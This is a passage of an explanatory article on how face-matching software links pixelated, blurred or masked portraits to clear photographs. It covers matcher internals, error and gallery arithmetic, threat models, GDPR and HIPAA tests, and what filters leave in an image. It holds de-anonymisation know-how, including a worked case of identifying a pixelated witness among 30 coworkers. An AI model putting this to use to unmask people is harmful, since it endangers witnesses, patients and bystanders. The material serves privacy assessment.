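# Re-identifying pixelated, blurred and masked faces: how face matchers link anonymised portraits to clear photographs

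## How a face matcher links two photographs

Re-identifying an obscured face means identifying the person in a portrait that hides their face. In a typical case, a newspaper blurs a witness's face, or a clinic publishes a patient's portrait with a bar over the eyes, while clear photographs of the same person are already online, on an employer's staff page or a social network. A face matcher is software that turns face images into lists of numbers and compares the lists to decide whether the images show the same person. It can compare the obscured portrait with each clear photograph, so nobody has to recognise the hidden face by eye.

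Three ways of anonymising a face are common. Pixelation, also called mosaicing, divides the face into square blocks and gives each block its average colour. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the spread of the weights is called sigma. Masking covers all or part of the face with a uniform patch or an object.

Police forces and news outlets have long relied on pixelation and blurring, which work against human viewers. In *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, Hao, Güera and colleagues (2019) pointed out that software can still identify people from the traces these filters leave, and concluded that human perception is no longer the standard for judging them. Software can identify a face that human viewers cannot because of how a matcher processes a picture.

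### From a picture to a score

A face matcher first uses a detector to locate the face in the picture. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide faces, gives RetinaFace as a typical example. The detector may find nothing in a heavily obscured portrait, but that is poor protection because a person can mark the face by hand.

The software then aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates, scales and crops the picture to put them in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five such points and crops of 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment removes differences unrelated to identity, such as a tilted head or a more distant camera.

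A neural network then converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists. Deng and colleagues used 512 numbers, as do many later matchers. A colour crop of that size holds 37,632 values, so the network discards most of the picture. In general, no single entry represents a nameable feature, such as the width of the nose, so only comparisons between whole lists are meaningful.

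Before comparing, the matcher normalises each embedding: it divides the 512 numbers by the length of the list, taken as an arrow in 512-dimensional space. Every arrow now has length one and ends somewhere on the surface of a sphere, and the only thing that distinguishes two faces is the direction in which their arrows point. The cosine similarity of two normalised embeddings $a$ and $b$ measures how far the directions agree:

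$$\cos\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{512} a_k b_k$$

It equals 1 when the arrows coincide, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In the last step, the matcher compares the score with a threshold and accepts the two pictures as the same person if the score reaches it. Hao and colleagues set the threshold at the value that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation images. Operators of real systems more often start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face matchers. NIST also cautions against reading a score as a probability. Some developers score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and the scale can change between versions of one product.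 A similarity of 0.6 is therefore uninformative until somebody has measured how often photographs of two different people score at least 0.6 on that matcher.

None of these steps requires a clear face. The network returns 512 numbers for any crop, whether it shows a sharp portrait, a grid of coloured squares or a wall. Linking an obscured portrait to a person therefore depends on whether its embedding is still closer to the embeddings of that person's clear photographs than to those of other people.

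### Why one person's photographs end up together

Training produces this arrangement. The best-known recipe is ArcFace, which Wei and colleagues describe as the most prevalent matcher in research on hiding faces. In their largest standard training run, Deng and colleagues showed the network 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. During training the network has an extra final layer that holds one arrow for each of those people. That arrow serves as the person's centre. For each image the software measures the angle $\theta_j$ between the image's embedding and every centre $j$, and it computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small. For an image of person $t$, the software gives each of the $n$ people in the training set a score: $z_t = s\cos(\theta_t + m)$ for the right person and $z_j = s\cos\theta_j$ for everybody else. The loss is then

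$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

The sum runs over all $n$ people, including the correct one. Deng and colleagues set the scale $s$ to 64 and the margin $m$ to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is the correct person's share of the total score. It grows when $\theta_t$ shrinks or the angles $\theta_j$ widen, so lowering the loss pulls the image towards the correct person's centre and pushes it away from everyone else's.

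The margin deliberately makes the training task harder. Suppose an image lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from another person's centre. Without the margin, the two cosines are 0.77 and 0.34. Once both are multiplied by 64, the gap is so wide that the correct person gets a probability of almost 100%. The loss is then almost zero, so training barely moves the image any closer to its centre. With the margin, the software treats the 40 degrees as nearly 69. The cosines become 0.36 and 0.34, the correct person's probability falls to about 80%, and the remaining loss makes training pull the image closer. The loss approaches zero only when the image is nearer to its own centre than to any other by more than about 29 degrees.

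Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, using a smaller network trained on half a million images. The margin mainly tightened each person's cluster. The angle between a photograph and the average embedding of its own person averaged 28 degrees with the margin, compared with 34 degrees without it. The angle between one person's average embedding and the nearest other person's hardly changed, staying at about 66 degrees.

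After training, the software discards the centres and keeps only the part that computes embeddings. The matcher therefore has no built-in list of people, and it can match faces that were not in its training data. Deng and colleagues removed everyone who appeared in both the training and the test data so that their results would show this. Someone hiding their face can still be identified from a single clear photograph in a gallery, even if they have never been in any training set.

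A person's embeddings cluster less tightly when the photographs differ in pose or age. Deng and colleagues found that these differences markedly widened the angles between images of the same person, until some overlapped with the angles between strangers. Later designs try to allow for such variation. AdaFace, for example, adapts the margin to the quality of the image. Obscuring a face deliberately adds another difference, and it defeats a matcher to the extent that it moves the portrait's embedding further from those of the person's clear photographs than the nearest stranger's embedding is.

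### Verification, identification and their errors

In these tests, a face matcher compares a query image with a clean gallery. The query image, which NIST calls the "probe", shows the person somebody wants to identify, and here it is usually an obscured portrait. The clean gallery is a collection of clear face photographs, usually with names attached. A gallery entry can also carry other context instead of a name, and a link to the page where the photograph appeared may be enough to identify the person.

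Verification is deciding whether two images show the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the miss rate, so either figure means little without the other.

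Identification means searching a gallery for the person in the query. In the default design that NIST describes, the matcher compares the query with every gallery entry and sorts the scores. Depending on the operator, the system may then return only candidates above a threshold, or a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. Police investigators have traditionally used the second method, in which a human reviewer decides whether any of the candidates match.

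In a closed-set search, the person is known to be in the gallery, and the usual measure is the rank-1 rate, the share of queries for which the right person comes first. In an open-set search, the person may be absent. Rank alone can then mislead, because a system that returns eight candidates for every query will return eight strangers when the right person is missing. NIST therefore reports two figures for open-set searches at a fixed threshold: the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them, and the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for absent people that return anyone.

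### Accuracy on clear photographs

On good photographs the best matchers now make very few errors. In March NEC (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's identification test with an error rate of 0.06%. In a company release carried by JCN Newswire (2025) the year before, NEC defined the error rate as the share of searches that missed the right person in a gallery of 12 million people photographed by law enforcement, with the threshold set so that 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false candidate. By that definition, 0.06% is six misses in 10,000 searches. In August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that it had taken first place in all the mugshot identification tests, including the one with 12 million people, and said that it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Its announcement gives no absolute error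 rate.

Even mid-ranked algorithms are highly accurate. In a 2026 update of NIST's verification test, which covers more than 350 algorithms, Iris ID placed no higher than 112th in any category. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that it missed only 1.08% of true pairs of border photographs, with the threshold set at one false match in a million comparisons.

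These figures depend on good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Algorithms have since become more tolerant of poor images, but NIST still lists blur and bad exposure among the causes of misses. In 2019, NIST reported that for at least 5% of images, those affected by ageing or poor quality, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. An obscured portrait can therefore score below any sensible threshold and still lead a reviewer to the right name, so a test that only checks scores against a threshold is weak evidence that a filter prevents identification.

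Deng and colleagues compared their 2018 matcher with published human results on pairs of faces. On ordinary pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the matcher was right 99.8% of the time and individual people 97.3%. The matcher's lead was wider on pairs taken years apart (95.5% against 82.3%) and on pairs with large differences in pose (92.1% against 81.2%). These tests involved no filters, so they do not measure what a matcher recovers from an obscured face, but they do cast doubt on the common habit of judging a blur by looking at it.

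### What the size of the gallery does

An error rate that looks negligible for one comparison grows in a search, because every entry in the gallery is another chance to go wrong. If the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million, and the gallery holds 10 million faces, then

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

so the searcher should expect ten strangers above the threshold, besides the right person if that person is enrolled. Ten false names make an automatic decision impossible. They are a short list all the same for somebody who knows the subject's town or approximate age.

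By the same arithmetic, large searches need very strict thresholds. A matcher that compares faces one to one needs a false match rate of about one in four billion to return a false candidate in only 0.3% of searches over 12 million people.

The false match rate also varies between groups of people. In NIST's slides, one algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000, had a measured rate of about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Multiplying the rate by the gallery size also assumes that comparisons are independent, which is false for products that search by an index or adjust each score to the rest of the gallery. With some of those products, false alarms hardly increase as the gallery grows.

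Closed-set searches call for a different calculation, since no threshold is involved. The right person comes first only if every stranger in the gallery scores lower. Suppose that a random stranger outscores the true match with probability $p$, and that the gallery holds $N$ people, one of them the right one. Then

$$\text{rank-1 rate} = (1-p)^{N-1}$$

Suppose an accurate matcher or a weak disguise makes $p$, the chance that a given stranger outscores the right person, one in 10,000. Among 530 people, the number in the FaceScrub research dataset that Hao and colleagues used, the rank-1 rate (the share of searches in which the right person scores highest) is about 95%. Among 6,084 people it is 54%. Among a million it is almost nil, because about a hundred strangers will outscore the right person. A rank-1 rate is therefore close to meaningless without the gallery size.

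The formula simplifies by assuming that strangers are independent and that $p$ is the same for every query. In practice, $p$ varies between portraits. A stranger may have almost no chance of outscoring the true match for a distinctive face, or for one that the filter altered only slightly, but may easily do so for another face. Suppose that $p$ is zero for half the portraits and two in 10,000 for the other half. The average is still one in 10,000, and in a small gallery the results would be indistinguishable from those with the same $p$ for every portrait.

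| People in the gallery | Rank-1 rate if every portrait has p = 1 in 10,000 | Rank-1 rate if half have p = 0 and half 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 530 | 95% | 95% |
| 6,084 | 54% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | almost nil | 50% |

Because portraits vary, extrapolating with a single $p$ from a rank-1 rate measured on a few hundred people always underestimates how many portraits a large search can still identify. The filter therefore protects fewer people than the estimate suggests.

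Large galleries reduce accuracy far less when the photographs are clear. Deng and colleagues searched for 530 people among a million images of others, in a benchmark called MegaFace, and first obtained a rank-1 rate of 81.0%. Because identification lagged so far behind verification, they checked the dataset by hand and corrected many photographs that had the wrong name attached. The rate rose to 98.4%. Wrong labels had caused much of the matcher's apparent weakness, and they can also mislead anyone who tests a filter on photographs collected from the web.

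The formula converts 98.4% against a million images to a $p$ of about one in 60 million. If a filter raised $p$ to one in 10,000, a stranger would be about 6,000 times as likely to outscore the true match. If it affected every portrait equally, a single-name search through a million faces would almost always fail. With the same filter, a search through website photographs of a company's 530 employees would still put the right name first 19 times out of 20.

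## Deciding whom the face must be hidden from

A filter's protection depends heavily on the gallery, so nobody can call a blur strong enough without deciding who might try to identify the face and which clear photographs that person could compare it with. *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, by Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues, describes such an observer by their goal, background knowledge and capabilities (the kinds of attack they can run). The gallery needs separate treatment, because two observers with the same software may have very different collections of photographs.

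### The observer

| Observer | Clear photographs available | What else the observer has |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger without a search service | Whatever an ordinary web search turns up | The caption, place and date |
| An acquaintance | Personal photographs and social media contacts | Memory of the person's hair, build, clothes and habits |
| Someone with a short list of candidates | A few photographs of each candidate | Good reason to think that the right person is on the list |
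| A user of a face search service | Photographs collected from the web | Possibly nothing, since the search starts from the picture |
| A state agency | Custody photographs and, where the law allows, licence or passport pictures | Legal power to demand other records |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance in July 2026 that covers a similar range of observers. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list friends, neighbours and colleagues among the possible observers, along with rogue employees, investigative journalists, cybercriminals, unethical companies, and police and intelligence agencies at home and abroad. An assessor chooses which of them to consider based on who will receive the data, directly or indirectly.

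Observers can also combine their knowledge and tools. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company cannot re-identify people itself but could easily hire an expert who can, so the expert's technique counts as the company's own. With portraits, a neighbour may supply five likely names while a cousin runs the face-matching software. Judging each observer alone would underestimate the risk.

### The gallery

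An observer can easily build a small gallery from a staff page, a school yearbook or the contacts of one social media account. Because the observer chooses whom to include, the gallery probably contains the person whose face was hidden.

Police galleries are far larger. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FBI's face-search unit had access to more than 641 million photographs, many of them from other agencies' collections, such as state driving-licence records.

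Private companies have built galleries of similar size or larger. When Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021, it promised to delete more than a billion face templates, according to *Explaining facial recognition* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined a company that sells face search to police and intelligence services, and said its database held more than 30 billion photographs. These figures are at least two years old, and a gallery that draws on the web can keep growing, so 30 billion is better read as a minimum for the largest collections in 2026.

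Thirty billion photographs is several times the world's population, so many people must appear more than once. This helps the searcher, because ten clear photographs of a person are more likely than one to include the pose, lighting or age of the obscured portrait. The gallery-size calculation in the previous section assumed one photograph per person, so it leaves out this advantage.

Whether a gallery includes the person matters as much as how many photographs it holds. Someone with no photographs online may be absent from a gallery of billions but still appear in a cousin's wedding album. For that person, an acquaintance who has such photographs is a greater risk than a stranger who can search the larger gallery.

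Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance footage. Publishers should be cautious about relying on this ban. The EDPB assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence that a prohibition goes unenforced or that the observer is beyond its reach. The company in the Dutch case had no office in the EU and called the fine unenforceable.

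### What the observer knows about the filter

Hao and colleagues set out three levels of knowledge an observer might have. At the lowest level, the observer knows nothing about filters and uses an ordinary matcher trained only on clear faces. At the middle level, the observer has trained a matcher on faces obscured with filters other than the one used in the picture. At the highest level, the observer knows the exact filter and its setting and can train a matcher on faces obscured in the same way. Hao and colleagues called this last observer both the strongest and the most realistic.

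Security engineers have assumed the last case since the nineteenth century. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher must stay safe even if the enemy captures its design. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In *FaceLinkGen* (2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues apply the principle to face protection, whose safety should depend on keeping a key secret and never on hiding the algorithm.

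Ordinary blurs and mosaics have no key. The publisher could keep only the filter's setting secret, and an observer can often work it out from the picture. Anyone can count the blocks across a pixelated face. The sigma of a Gaussian blur is harder to estimate, but there are few plausible values, and an observer can try them all. The observer may not even need the exact value. Tekli and colleagues included an observer who knew that the filter was a blur but not how strong it was, and they found that an attack trained at one well-chosen strength worked against a range of others.

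Training material is just as easy to obtain. The observer can run the filter over a public dataset of clear faces to produce as many pairs of clear and obscured images as the attack needs. Guo and colleagues assume that an observer does the same with more elaborate protection tools, because attackers can use any tool that the public can. They also assume that the observer does not know the random choices the tool made while processing a particular picture. Such a choice works like a key if the treatment really depends on it and the operator discards it afterwards.

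This standard is stricter than needed against most curious neighbours today, who will not train a neural network. But a published portrait remains available for years, and somebody else can train the network once and share it. The EDPB considers that most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary hardware in reasonable time, and it expects AI agents to cut the cost further. If publishers assume that an attacker knows exactly how the filter works, they lose some image quality but don't have to guess how long an attack will stay difficult.

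Tekli and colleagues treat a list of the people in the dataset as a separate kind of knowledge an observer may have. An observer who knows the filter but has no names can only try to restore the faces. One who also has the names can train a matcher on those people. In the study's strongest test on blurred faces, such a matcher re-identified 692 of 854. A large web gallery partly makes up for a missing list because it also supplies candidates.

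### A name, a likeness or a trait

The most obvious harm is that somebody identifies the person, usually by name. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can be identified without being named. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that somebody could treat them differently. Matching a blurred photograph of a patient to an unnamed dating profile would count as identification.

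Producing a recognisable likeness is a different harm from linking a portrait to other images of the same person. A patient may mind a clear picture of their face circulating beside their diagnosis, whether or not anyone attaches a name. Guo and colleagues tested protections against each harm. They first attacked login systems that check a user's identity without showing the operator the face, where the danger is that someone recovers a likeness. From the protected data they generated new faces that two commercial matchers accepted as the same person in 75% to over 99% of cases. They also attacked portraits altered so that friends would still recognise the person but software would not, where the danger is linking. For 48% to 90% of queries, their matcher ranked an image of the right person first. None of these methods was a blur or a mosaic, so the percentages do not apply to blurred or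 pixelated faces, but the distinction between the two harms does. A matcher may link a mosaic in which no viewer can make out a face, and a restored portrait may look convincing while showing somebody who does not exist.

The third harm is disclosure of traits such as age, sex or skin tone. Hao and colleagues class these as features that do not reveal identity, which is reasonable for one trait in a large population but not for a short list of candidates. Suppose a witness is one of 40 people, half of them women, and a quarter of those women are over 60. If the witness is a woman over 60, a filter that leaves sex and approximate age visible narrows the list to five before any matcher runs. A single trait can also do harm, for instance by making a workplace complaint traceable when only one member of the team is over 60.

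### The European legal test

The purpose of de-identifying data is legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identify a person (Rijo 2026, *Explaining de-identification*). The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, and a picture is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person in it by means "reasonably likely" to be used. To judge this, an assessor must consider cost, time, the available technology and how it is developing.

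The leading recent ruling, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), concerns written comments rather than pictures. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could connect the codes with names. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the comments were still personal data for the agency, but might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by cross-checking with other information. The case arose under the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but the Court gives "personal data" the same meaning under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* explains.

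Under the ruling, a blurred portrait is still personal data for a clinic that has the original photograph on file. For anyone else, whether it is personal data depends on whether they can identify the subject from the blurred copy. The Court added that data that are not personal for one holder can become personal when that holder makes them available to people with the means to identify the subject. Publishing a portrait makes it available to anyone with internet access, including people who have a face matcher. Whether a published portrait is anonymous therefore depends on what the most capable plausible reader could do with it, not the average reader.

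The earlier case *OC v Commission* (2024) supports that reading. The Court considered whether readers of a press release that described a person without naming them could identify that person by adding information from the internet. The readers included investigative journalists, who have above-average research skills, and the EDPB takes the case to mean that an assessor must also judge such a text from the journalists' perspective.

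The Court disregards a means of identification if the risk of someone being identified is insignificant in practice, either because the law forbids it or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A face search takes so little labour that the second ground will seldom help a publisher whose filter leaves a usable embedding.

The EDPB's draft turns this into three criteria. Data pass if they contain no unique record of one person, nobody can link them with other data about that person, and they allow no specific and meaningful inference about an individual. An assessor can apply the criteria separately for each observer or use a simpler, stricter method that ignores differences between observers. An obscured portrait that a matcher can link to a clear photograph fails the second criterion. Failure normally leads to further analysis, but if the clear photograph appears with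 a name, the portrait is personal data for anyone who can make the link.

A picture that fails the test can still be published lawfully. But the GDPR applies, so the publisher needs a legal basis and must give the person pictured certain information, subject to national exemptions for journalism. In the EDPB's view, the publisher also should not describe the picture as "anonymous".

This guidance is a draft and may still change. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also negotiating amendments to the GDPR. In October the member states agreed to keep its existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and must now settle the text with the European Parliament.

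### Full-face photographs in US health privacy rules

The US rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind most health care providers and insurers and offer two ways to de-identify a record. Under the first, called safe harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including "full face photographic images and any comparable images" and any other unique identifying characteristic. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

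A clinic that puts a bar over a patient's eyes cannot assume that it has met this standard, because the rule does not define a "comparable image" or mention bars, blurs or mosaics. Leaving the face out of the picture is the cautious choice.

The second way is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must conclude, and document, that there is a very small risk of an anticipated recipient identifying the patient from the picture, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert can use a face matcher test as evidence. The conclusion is much harder to defend for a picture on a public website than for one that stays inside a research group, because the website's anticipated recipients include everybody. If neither way works, the clinic can ask the patient for written authorisation to publish.

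### A witness in a news photograph

Suppose a newspaper pixelates the face of a witness to a warehouse robbery. The defendant's friends want to know who talked, and they know it was one of the 30 people on shift that night. They can collect photographs of all 30 from social media, count the blocks in the mosaic and pay somebody to train a matcher.

With so few candidates, even poor evidence is useful. Assume that the filter has damaged the face so badly that only 60% of true pairs reach a certain score, while 1% of pairs of strangers also reach it. Before the comparison, the odds that a given worker is the witness are 1 to 29. If that worker's photograph reaches the score, the odds become

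$$\frac{1}{29} \times \frac{0.60}{0.01} = \frac{60}{29}$$

which is a probability of about 67%, up from 3%. At the same threshold, a search through a million strangers would return about 10,000 of them and tell the searcher almost nothing.

A court might not act on a match that is 67% likely to be right, but people who intimidate witnesses might. They would threaten the wrong colleague a third of the time, so a filter that leaves weak and misleading traces endangers people who are not in the picture. A sensible target is that the published face should not improve these observers' original one-in-30 chance of guessing correctly. Meeting it also means hiding traits such as age and sex, which could shorten the list without any software.

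Laws against intimidation give the newspaper little reassurance, because the EDPB accepts that unlawful means can count as reasonably likely to be used if the gains outweigh the effort and the risk of punishment, as they may for somebody facing prison. The threat need not come from a sophisticated gang. Hao and colleagues gave the example of a viewer who wants to know whether an obscured face on the television news belongs to an acquaintance. That takes one comparison, against a gallery containing only the acquaintance.

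### A bystander in a street scene

Suppose a photographer publishes a picture of a busy shopping street and blurs a woman in the background. An observer with only the picture has millions of candidates to search, so even a moderate blur can protect her unless her face is distinctive. If the observer does identify her, they usually learn only that she went shopping.

The EDPB advises against relying on a lack of motivation to re-identify people, which is hard to prove and can change. Faces can also be collected automatically without anyone being interested in a particular person. In the portrait attacks by Guo and colleagues, the observer is a web scraper that stores an embedding of every face it finds and searches them later.

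The number of bystanders matters as well as the number of candidates. If a street-imaging company publishes 100,000 blurred faces and a matcher correctly identifies one in a thousand, 100 people are identified despite the blurring. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. It makes an allowance for cases where the searcher cannot tell the few correct results from the many wrong ones. Face matchers often weaken the case for that allowance because they score each result, and an unusually high score can indicate which identifications are reliable.

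Some observers can identify a person without seeing the face. In another of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, and the combination singles that person out. A neighbour who knows the suit and the dog can name that person, however heavily the face is blurred.

For a single ordinary street scene, the photographer can reasonably plan for someone who uses a face search service and knows the filter but has no list of candidates. But outside a clinic or at a protest, being there is itself sensitive, and an employer, a relative or the police may already have a few names in mind. The bystander then faces the same kind of observer as the warehouse witness and needs the same protection.

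## What pixelation and blurring leave in a face

Every observer, whatever their resources, has to work with what the filter left in the picture. Pixelation and Gaussian blur remove fine detail and keep coarse detail, and a short formula for each gives the size of the detail that remains.

The important measure is size relative to the face. Light and dark vertical stripes laid over a portrait have four cycles per face width if they go from light to dark and back four times across the face. Any photograph is mathematically a sum of such patterns, with different directions, spacings and contrasts, so the effect of a blur on stripes determines its effect on a face. On a face 14 cm wide, stripes as wide as a 3 cm eye have about 2.3 cycles per face width, stripes as wide as the thickness of a 1 cm eyebrow have 7, and stripes as wide as a 1 mm wrinkle have 70.

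### What a mosaic keeps

Suppose a face is $W$ pixels wide and the filter divides it into $n$ blocks from side to side, so that each block measures $b = W/n$ pixels. If $X_{i,j}$ is the brightness of the original pixel in column $i$ and row $j$, every pixel in block $B$ receives the value

$$Y_B = \frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{(i,j)\in B} X_{i,j}$$

In a colour picture the software does this separately for red, green and blue.

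One cycle needs at least one light block and one dark block, so $n$ blocks across a face can show at most $n/2$ cycles per face width. Fourteen blocks across a 14 cm face are each 1 cm wide and show up to 7 cycles, just enough to show a thick eyebrow. Eight blocks show up to 4 cycles. Three blocks, each nearly 5 cm wide, show at most 1.5 cycles, which is too coarse to separate an eye from the cheek below it.

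Averaging also weakens detail just below the limit, leaving at most 64% of the contrast at exactly $n/2$ cycles. Some detail beyond the limit still appears in the block colours as a false, coarser pattern, which is why moving the grid by a few pixels changes the colours. The edges between blocks add sharp lines that were not in the face.

### What a blur keeps

In the weighted average that a Gaussian blur computes, nearer pixels count for more. By the formula in Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, a pixel at distance $d$ from the centre has the weight

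$$w(d) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with both $d$ and sigma, written $\sigma$, measured in pixels. Blurred stripes are still stripes with the same spacing, and only their contrast falls. To find by how much, take a stripe pattern with $c$ cycles per face width and average it with these weights. Neighbours on the left and right cancel except for their cosine part, and the sum comes to

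$$\text{share of contrast left} = e^{-2\pi^2\left(\sigma c / W\right)^2}$$

The exponent contains the square of $c$, so contrast falls slowly at first and then very fast. For a sigma of 12.5 pixels on a face 256 pixels wide:

| Cycles per face width | Contrast left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.0006% |

An ordinary image file stores each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. After blurring, stripes running from pure black to pure white at 16 cycles would vary by about 0.0015 of one level, so rounding to whole numbers erases them. Real software cuts the weights off at some distance from the centre pixel, which lets through slightly more than the formula gives, but still well under one level. At 8 cycles, stripes of the same original contrast would vary by about 13 levels. A viewer may hardly notice such faint detail beneath the strong, coarse shading, but it remains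 in the file, where a program can use it.

A blur this strong still leaves roughly $\pi \times 8^2 \approx 200$ independent numbers for each colour, counting patterns in every direction up to 8 cycles. That is about as many as a 14 by 14 mosaic, which leaves 196, but the blur would probably look safer because it has no visible structure.

A blur loses information only when its output is rounded. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, points out that two different pictures never produce the same result when the blur is computed at full precision. A mosaic loses information even without rounding, because many different faces share the same block averages.

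Blurring a picture twice strengthens the blur only modestly. The two contrast factors multiply, so the result is the same as one blur with a sigma 1.41 times as large.

### Which features survive

At 14 blocks, or with the blur in the table, most of the layout of a face remains. The eyes are dark patches at a measurable distance from each other and from the mouth. The brows merge into a band whose height and slope are still visible. The hairline, the jaw outline, the ratio of the face's height to its width, and the tones of skin, hair and beard also remain because they are coarse features. Wrinkles, eyelashes, skin texture and the exact edge of the lips disappear.

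When a face is only three blocks across, its layout is mostly lost too. The image still shows how the tone of the forehead compares with that of the cheeks and chin, which may reveal a fringe or a beard, and any difference between the left and right sides. Even a single block covering the whole face keeps its average colour, which is useless for searching a large gallery but can separate two candidates with very different skin tones.

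Most of these features also change from one photograph to the next. A haircut changes the visible hairline, and a lamp to one side leaves half the face in shadow.

### Why capacity is not identity

A 3 by 3 colour mosaic contains 9 blocks with 3 colour values each, and each value takes 8 bits, so it can hold

$$9 \times 3 \times 8 = 216 \text{ bits}$$

Singling out one person on Earth takes 33 bits, because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^{33}$, or about 8.6 billion, people. In theory, nine coloured squares can hold more than six times that many bits.

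In practice they fall far short of that, because lighting, pose and expression account for much of the variation between images. Mahloujifar and colleagues model a person as the spread of all images of their face from different angles and in different light. An observer can tell two people apart to the extent that their spreads do not overlap. The spreads of two similar-looking siblings overlap considerably even without a filter. A filter protects people by making the spreads of unrelated faces overlap as well.

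A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a block value differs between people with a standard deviation $s$, and between photographs of the same person with a standard deviation $v$. If both follow a bell curve, a result from Shannon's information theory gives the amount that one value reveals about identity:

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{v^2}\right) \text{ bits}$$

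If lighting and pose change a block as much as switching to a different person does, then $s = v$ and the value carries half a bit instead of eight. If all 27 values were independent, the mosaic would carry 13.5 bits about identity, enough to pick out one person in about 11,600. The true figure is probably lower because the values are correlated. Lighter skin, for example, raises most of them together.

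Thirteen bits are too few to identify one person in the world's population, but picking one person out of 530 takes only 9 bits, and picking the warehouse witness out of 30 colleagues takes 5. This makes it less surprising that a network Hao and colleagues trained on nine-block mosaics named the right person out of 530 about a third of the time.

The result depends heavily on $v$. If the obscured portrait and the gallery photograph come from the same studio session, lighting and pose hardly differ, so $v$ is small. If $s$ is four times $v$, each value carries about 2 bits and the 27 values together carry about 55, again assuming they are independent. The worst case is when a publisher pixelates a photograph that is already online in clear form. Only the cropping and compression then vary, and an observer can pixelate the clear copy in the same way and compare the blocks directly. A picture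 taken for the occasion and never published elsewhere is safer than a filtered copy of somebody's profile photograph.

### Converting published settings

To compare two filters, we need to know their obfuscation strength, which is how coarse they are relative to the face. For pixelation, this is the number of blocks per face width, and for blur, it is sigma divided by face width. Most technical studies instead give a setting in pixels.

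For blur, that setting is usually the kernel size $K$, the width in pixels of the square over which the software averages. OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, and PyTorch, a machine-learning library, calculate sigma from it by the same rule, which Zhai and colleagues quote:

$$\sigma = 0.3\left(\frac{K-1}{2} - 1\right) + 0.8$$

A kernel size of 81 gives a sigma of 12.5 pixels. Hao and colleagues print the formula for sigma with a bracket in the wrong place, which would give about 5.0 for a kernel size of 35. Since they computed their kernels with OpenCV's function, the correct value is 5.6.

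The usual setting for pixelation is the window, the width of one block in pixels. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, used windows of up to 16 pixels on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and on the much smaller AT&T database of 40 people's faces.

The conversions below are first for a face that fills the width of the picture, and then for one that spans 60% of the width, as it might in a portrait with hair and background.

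| Study | Published setting | Strength if the face fills the width | Strength if the face spans 60% | Detail left if the face fills the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Kernel size 35, 128-pixel picture | Sigma 0.044 of face width | 0.073 | 9% of contrast at 8 cycles |
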